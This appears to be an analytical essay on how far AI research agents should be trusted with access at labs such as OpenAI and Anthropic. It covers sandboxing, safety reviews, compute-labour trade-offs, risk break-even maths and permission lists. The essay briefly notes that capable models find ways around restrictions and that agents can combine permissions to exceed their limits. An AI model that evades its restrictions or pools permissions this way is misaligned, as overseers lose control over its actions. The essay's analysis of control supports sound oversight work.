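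Physically disconnecting the data centres would cost much more. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler points out that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world. He doubts the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI's approach lets researchers stay where they are, but it depends on software and network settings that people have to keep secure.

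#### Reviews and repeated moves

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before its public release. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. Research may slow less, because researchers can work on the next model during a review, but delaying internal use could leave them with weaker agents for longer.

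Some disruptions that seemed one-off may also recur. OpenAI tightened its environments in July, August and September, each time because of an incident or new evidence about a model's capabilities. If stronger models keep requiring stricter environments, teams will have to move again. A team that lost two weeks to a move every three months would lose eight weeks a year, or about 15% of its time.

### Research after the restrictions

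OpenAI's published measures of research activity continued to rise. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give their agents, and that would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

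Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. The September pause may exaggerate that increase, because the strongest models were unavailable for 11 days. If researchers used agents half as much as usual on those days, the September average would have been about $1,840 without the pause, and the increase only 31%.

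More spending on agents doesn't necessarily produce better research. OpenAI's internal index of its models' capabilities is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that this index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index, which uses different benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. A few slow weeks could easily go unnoticed in an average over more than a year, and we can't tell from either figure how fast progress would have been without the restrictions.

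In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for tracking models' loss on text they have not seen, which measures a result of research directly and goes out of date much more slowly than benchmarks do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. The company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

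That acceleration is weak evidence that the restrictions did little to slow research. The measure tracks pretraining, which normally doesn't require a model to run code or use tools, so the container shutdown would have had little direct effect on it. Some of the improvement probably also came from research completed before July. A better test would compare models' performance after reinforcement learning with what OpenAI had predicted before the shutdown.

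There is also some evidence of slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. That period overlaps with the restrictions, but Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than the benchmarks behind the forecasts. His comparison would look much the same if the forecasts had been too optimistic and the restrictions had made no difference.

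## Do useful research agents end up needing wide authority?

The restrictions of summer 2026 interrupted a trend towards giving agents more access. In its article on containing Claude, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access was routine by the time of the article, and the company says it makes its developers more productive.

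Some people expect access to keep widening until useful agents have much the same authority as the researchers they work for. Others think people can keep making the few decisions that require authority while very large numbers of agents do bounded work. A compromise would set each agent's access according to how capable the model is and what kind of research it is doing.

### The case for wider access

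An idea earns an AI company little until it works in a core model, and small experiments don't perfectly predict the results of large ones. An agent that could take its idea from small runs to medium ones and then to the main run could correct the idea at each scale. If the agent has to stop after the small runs, it must hand the idea to someone who knows it less well.

People also become the bottleneck as agents get faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 for decisions that only people may make. If agents do the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours, and people's share of the time rises from 10% to 53%. At that point, letting agents make the decisions could save more time than any further improvement in the agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI could do almost all research tasks while progress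 was still limited by one thing that people do, such as setting the overall direction, and that automating this last thing could speed up progress dramatically.

Agent use is growing quickly enough to make this a practical concern. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many, and the tenth of researchers who used agents most each used more than $7,000 worth a day. According to an OpenAI figure quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

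Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading US laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. A laboratory with 2,000 researchers and 100,000 agents would have 50 agents per researcher. If each agent needed one decision a day from a researcher, and each decision took ten minutes, every researcher would spend more than eight hours a day making them.

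A cautious company also has to consider its rivals. If wide access made research 20% faster, a rival that allowed it would be more than two months ahead after a year. IFP, a US policy institute, warns that competition could push companies to invest in capabilities instead of monitoring and control.

The evidence for this position is suggestive at best. Anthropic doesn't say how much more productive its developers became, and an agent that can take down an internal service can't necessarily change the production training code or start a large run. OpenAI's ratio is weak evidence about access because it measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a kernel in a sealed sandbox counts as much as one that spends eight hours repairing the cluster. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio adds up the time of agents working in parallel, including those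 started by other agents, so it doesn't mean that one agent did three days of research in a day.

### Can more agents make up for less compute?

A company that keeps its agents under a tight compute cap might compensate by running more of them. Whether this works depends on how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies increase compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the research.

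Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, the answer was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and counted those instead:

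E = x × (research compute / training compute)

E is the effective number of near-frontier experiments, and x allows for learning from smaller ones. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper, while frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

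The difference matters a lot for capped agents. The table applies both elasticities to an invented laboratory where labour and compute start in balance and count equally, and the size of the largest models stays fixed.

| Change | Research effort at 2.58 | Research effort at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour, same compute | 4.6 times as much | No change |
| Ten times the labour, a tenth of the compute | 3.5 times as much | A tenth as much |

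If the estimate of 2.58 is right, the company could impose a severe cap, add agents and still end up with much more research. If the true value is near zero, the same policy would lose it nine-tenths of its research. Better extrapolation from small experiments would reduce that loss. The agent that can use 64 accelerators for a week has about 1/32,000 of the compute of the company's next large run, so x would have to be 32,000 for its whole allowance to count as one near-frontier experiment. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but it would rise if agents became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

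Neither estimate is reliable enough to base a policy on. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if it changed over time. Both also co-wrote the later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

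Cunningham and colleagues ask a broader question, whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more people or compute. In their rough calculation, this requires

1 × r × 6.5 > 1.

The 1 is the return to research, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 measures how strongly Epoch AI's capabilities index responds to better algorithms (a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points). The unknown r is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index, and it would have to exceed about 15% for the product to exceed 1. The paper estimates r at around 9% since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That makes the product about 0.6, though r has been rising.

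A tight cap would probably lower r, since a smarter agent with the same few accelerators can do only a limited amount of extra research. The estimate also slightly weakens the argument from competition. A rival with wide access could still pull ahead, but on these figures its lead would not yet reinforce itself.

Keeping agents to a few kinds of task can limit progress too. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and agents may work on only one of them. If they make it ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of what it was. Even if they cut that process's compute to zero, the total would still be 50%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, with the biggest gains where results are easy to check.

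They suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using agents as the labour would make the experiment cheaper and show the company directly whether a capped team gains more from extra agents or from extra accelerators. The company could also ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Theory alone won't answer the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, models how AI replaces human research labour but deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute.

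### The case for keeping authority with people

Even if research needs more large experiments, agents don't necessarily need the authority to start them. Scarce compute may make it easier for people to keep that authority. A company with enough compute for 20 tests a year near full scale has to choose 20 ideas, whether ten agents or ten thousand are proposing them. If each choice takes two days of careful review, one person could make all 20 in 40 working days, or about two months.

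OpenAI's experience is compatible with this arrangement, since people there still make the main research decisions. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, just after the company tightened its research environments. The record doesn't prove the restrictions were harmless, because OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot since 2025.

Narrow permissions can let agents work with less supervision. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. An agent with wide access needs more watching because more can go wrong. Work that would need days of constant supervision on the live cluster might need only a final review in a sandbox.

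Faults in large runs are a harder case because they can't wait for a weekly meeting. At $3 per accelerator-hour, 10,000 idle accelerators cost $30,000 an hour, so a fault at midnight that nobody sees until eight would cost $240,000. But the company could let an agent restart that run from its last checkpoint and wake an engineer for anything else, without giving it general authority over the cluster.

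The more serious weakness is that people may still make the final choice but lose most of their influence over what gets chosen. Suppose agents submit 2,000 proposals, another agent ranks them, and people pick 20 from the top 40. The ranking agent has no authority to start anything, yet it has eliminated 98% of the options. Researchers could check its judgement by reading a random sample of the rejected proposals and testing a few. This would use some of the scarce compute but would show whether good ideas were being lost.

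### When the extra value is worth the risk

An invented example helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Narrow access yields research worth 60 units a year, and a failure would cost 10. Wide access yields 100, and a failure would cost 10,000. If both have the same yearly probability of failure, p, wide access is better only when

100 − 10,000p > 60 − 10p,

which means p must be below 40/9,990, or about 0.4%. That is one failure in 250 years.

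The assumption of equal probabilities doesn't matter much. Narrow agents' failures do so little damage that even if they happened every other year, the break-even point for wide access would rise only to 0.45%. The other assumptions matter more, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Wide access pays below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Narrow access yields 90 | 0.1% |
| Narrow access yields 20 | 0.8% |
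| A failure with wide access costs 1,000 | 4% |
| A failure with wide access costs 100,000 | 0.04% |

Better experiments could reduce the uncertainty about research value. The loss is much harder to estimate, and a tenfold error in the estimate shifts the break-even point about tenfold.

A yearly limit of 0.4% also implies a very strict limit for each task. If agents with wide access carry out 10,000 tasks a year, each task can have a failure probability of at most about one in 2.5 million. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, the company would need about 7.5 million realistic tests without a single failure. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as the presence of barriers that limit the damage, and those barriers would narrow the agents' access.

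The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the company would pay only 1,000 of the 10,000, and the rest would fall on its customers, other companies and the public. The company's break-even probability is then about 4%. If the real probability is 2%, wide access is worth 80 to the company, compared with about 60 for narrow access. When everyone's losses are counted, wide access is worth −100. The company would have good commercial reasons to make a choice that leaves society much worse off.

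Outsiders may also benefit from the research. If it were worth ten times as much to society as to the company, the gain from wide access would be 400 units instead of 40, and society's break-even point would also be about 4%. Anyone making this argument has to show that the particular research lost under narrow access would have brought those benefits.

Competition affects the company's calculation more than society's. If a rival with wide access would take so many customers that narrow access yielded only 30 units, the company's break-even point would rise to 0.7%. But the rival would gain at least some of the 30 units the company lost, so society would lose less. If both companies switch to wide access to protect their sales, neither gains customers from the other, and the public faces two sources of risk. For this reason, IFP wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage the more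 cautious companies.

### Matching access to the model and the research

The example could also include a middle level of access, in which agents may read widely but change little. If this level yields 85 units and risks a loss of 500, it beats narrow access whenever the probability of failure is below about 5%, and beats wide access whenever that probability is above about 0.16%. People whose estimates of the probability differ by a factor of ten or more could therefore still agree on the middle level.

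A company could also choose a different level for each model and each kind of research. OpenAI did part of this in August with its stricter environments for Astra. A fuller set of rules might look like this:

| Research | Older model | Most capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Edit one file in a sandbox | The same |
| Diagnosing a failed run | Read all logs, repeat small jobs | Read the logs of that run |
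| Testing ideas on medium-sized models | Submit jobs within a quota | A person approves each job |
| Changing the monitoring software | A person approves each change | No access |

The most capable model would probably make the best use of wider limits, so it isn't obvious that it should have the tightest ones. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions. A stronger model might therefore be safer for routine work but more dangerous when something blocks its way. The right limits also depend on how well the systems around the model are defended. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released, but expected wider release of similar models to become appropriate as others strengthened critical systems.

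Rules for each model can also fail because permissions combine across agents. If the most capable model writes plans and an older model with wider permissions carries them out, a person would have to check the plans.

IFP applies a similar idea to public policy. It proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who doubts automation will ever go that far can easily accept a threshold, because they don't expect anyone to cross it. But IFP leaves open which activities the thresholds should cover, and that may be the hardest part to agree on.

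### Permission lists and least privilege

Outsiders now depend on remarks like Anthropic's to learn how much access agents have. Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation, propose that companies keep a list of the actions AI systems may take and the human review each action requires. The list would cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and reading sensitive data, and would note any important exceptions. They think this would be fairly easy, because a company that uses agents already has to make these decisions.

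In one entry, agents might be allowed to start runs of up to 600 accelerator-hours without review and up to 10,000 with a person's approval, but nothing larger. If the limit without review rose to 10,000 in the next year's list, readers could see how much access had widened and compare the change with the company's record of failures.

Practice may differ from the formal rules. Chan and colleagues note that managers might grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought. They also propose surveying researchers about important decisions, such as whether to launch a large run. Researchers would report, for example, whether AI supplied the options or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. In the case of the 2,000 proposals, the survey could reveal how much the ranking agent had decided, even though the permission list would show that people choose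 every large run.

A detailed list could help an attacker find weak points, so companies might publish only a summary, such as whether any agent can change production code on its own. Auditors or government officials could see the rest in confidence. They would also need a way to check it, since a company that fears regulation might understate how much it has automated.

A list makes access visible but doesn't limit it. Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in 2026 applies least privilege to AI agents and adds that an agent's permissions should change as its task does. Any extra access should require explicit authorisation, so that an agent doesn't inherit broad permissions set when it was first deployed. Under this guidance, the agent that tested the new optimiser would lose the right to submit jobs when the small experiments ended, and somebody would have to authorise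 a test on a larger model as a new task.

The guidance divides the work among several organisations. An agent's developer prohibits some actions, checks each use of a tool before it runs, and limits how often the agent can use it. The organisation that deploys the agent decides when a person must give fresh authorisation, and the cloud provider supplies the isolated environment. A frontier AI company may do most or all of this itself, so outside organisations might not notice if it relaxed a limit. The guidance is not law, though it draws on similar recommendations from governments in several countries.

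Least privilege also allows wide access if the task is wide enough. An agent that has to make the next model better at mathematics could plausibly need the training data, the cluster and the production code. A company could follow the guidance and still give its agents more authority every year by assigning them broader tasks. This would be easier to see if the permission list recorded the task that justified each permission.
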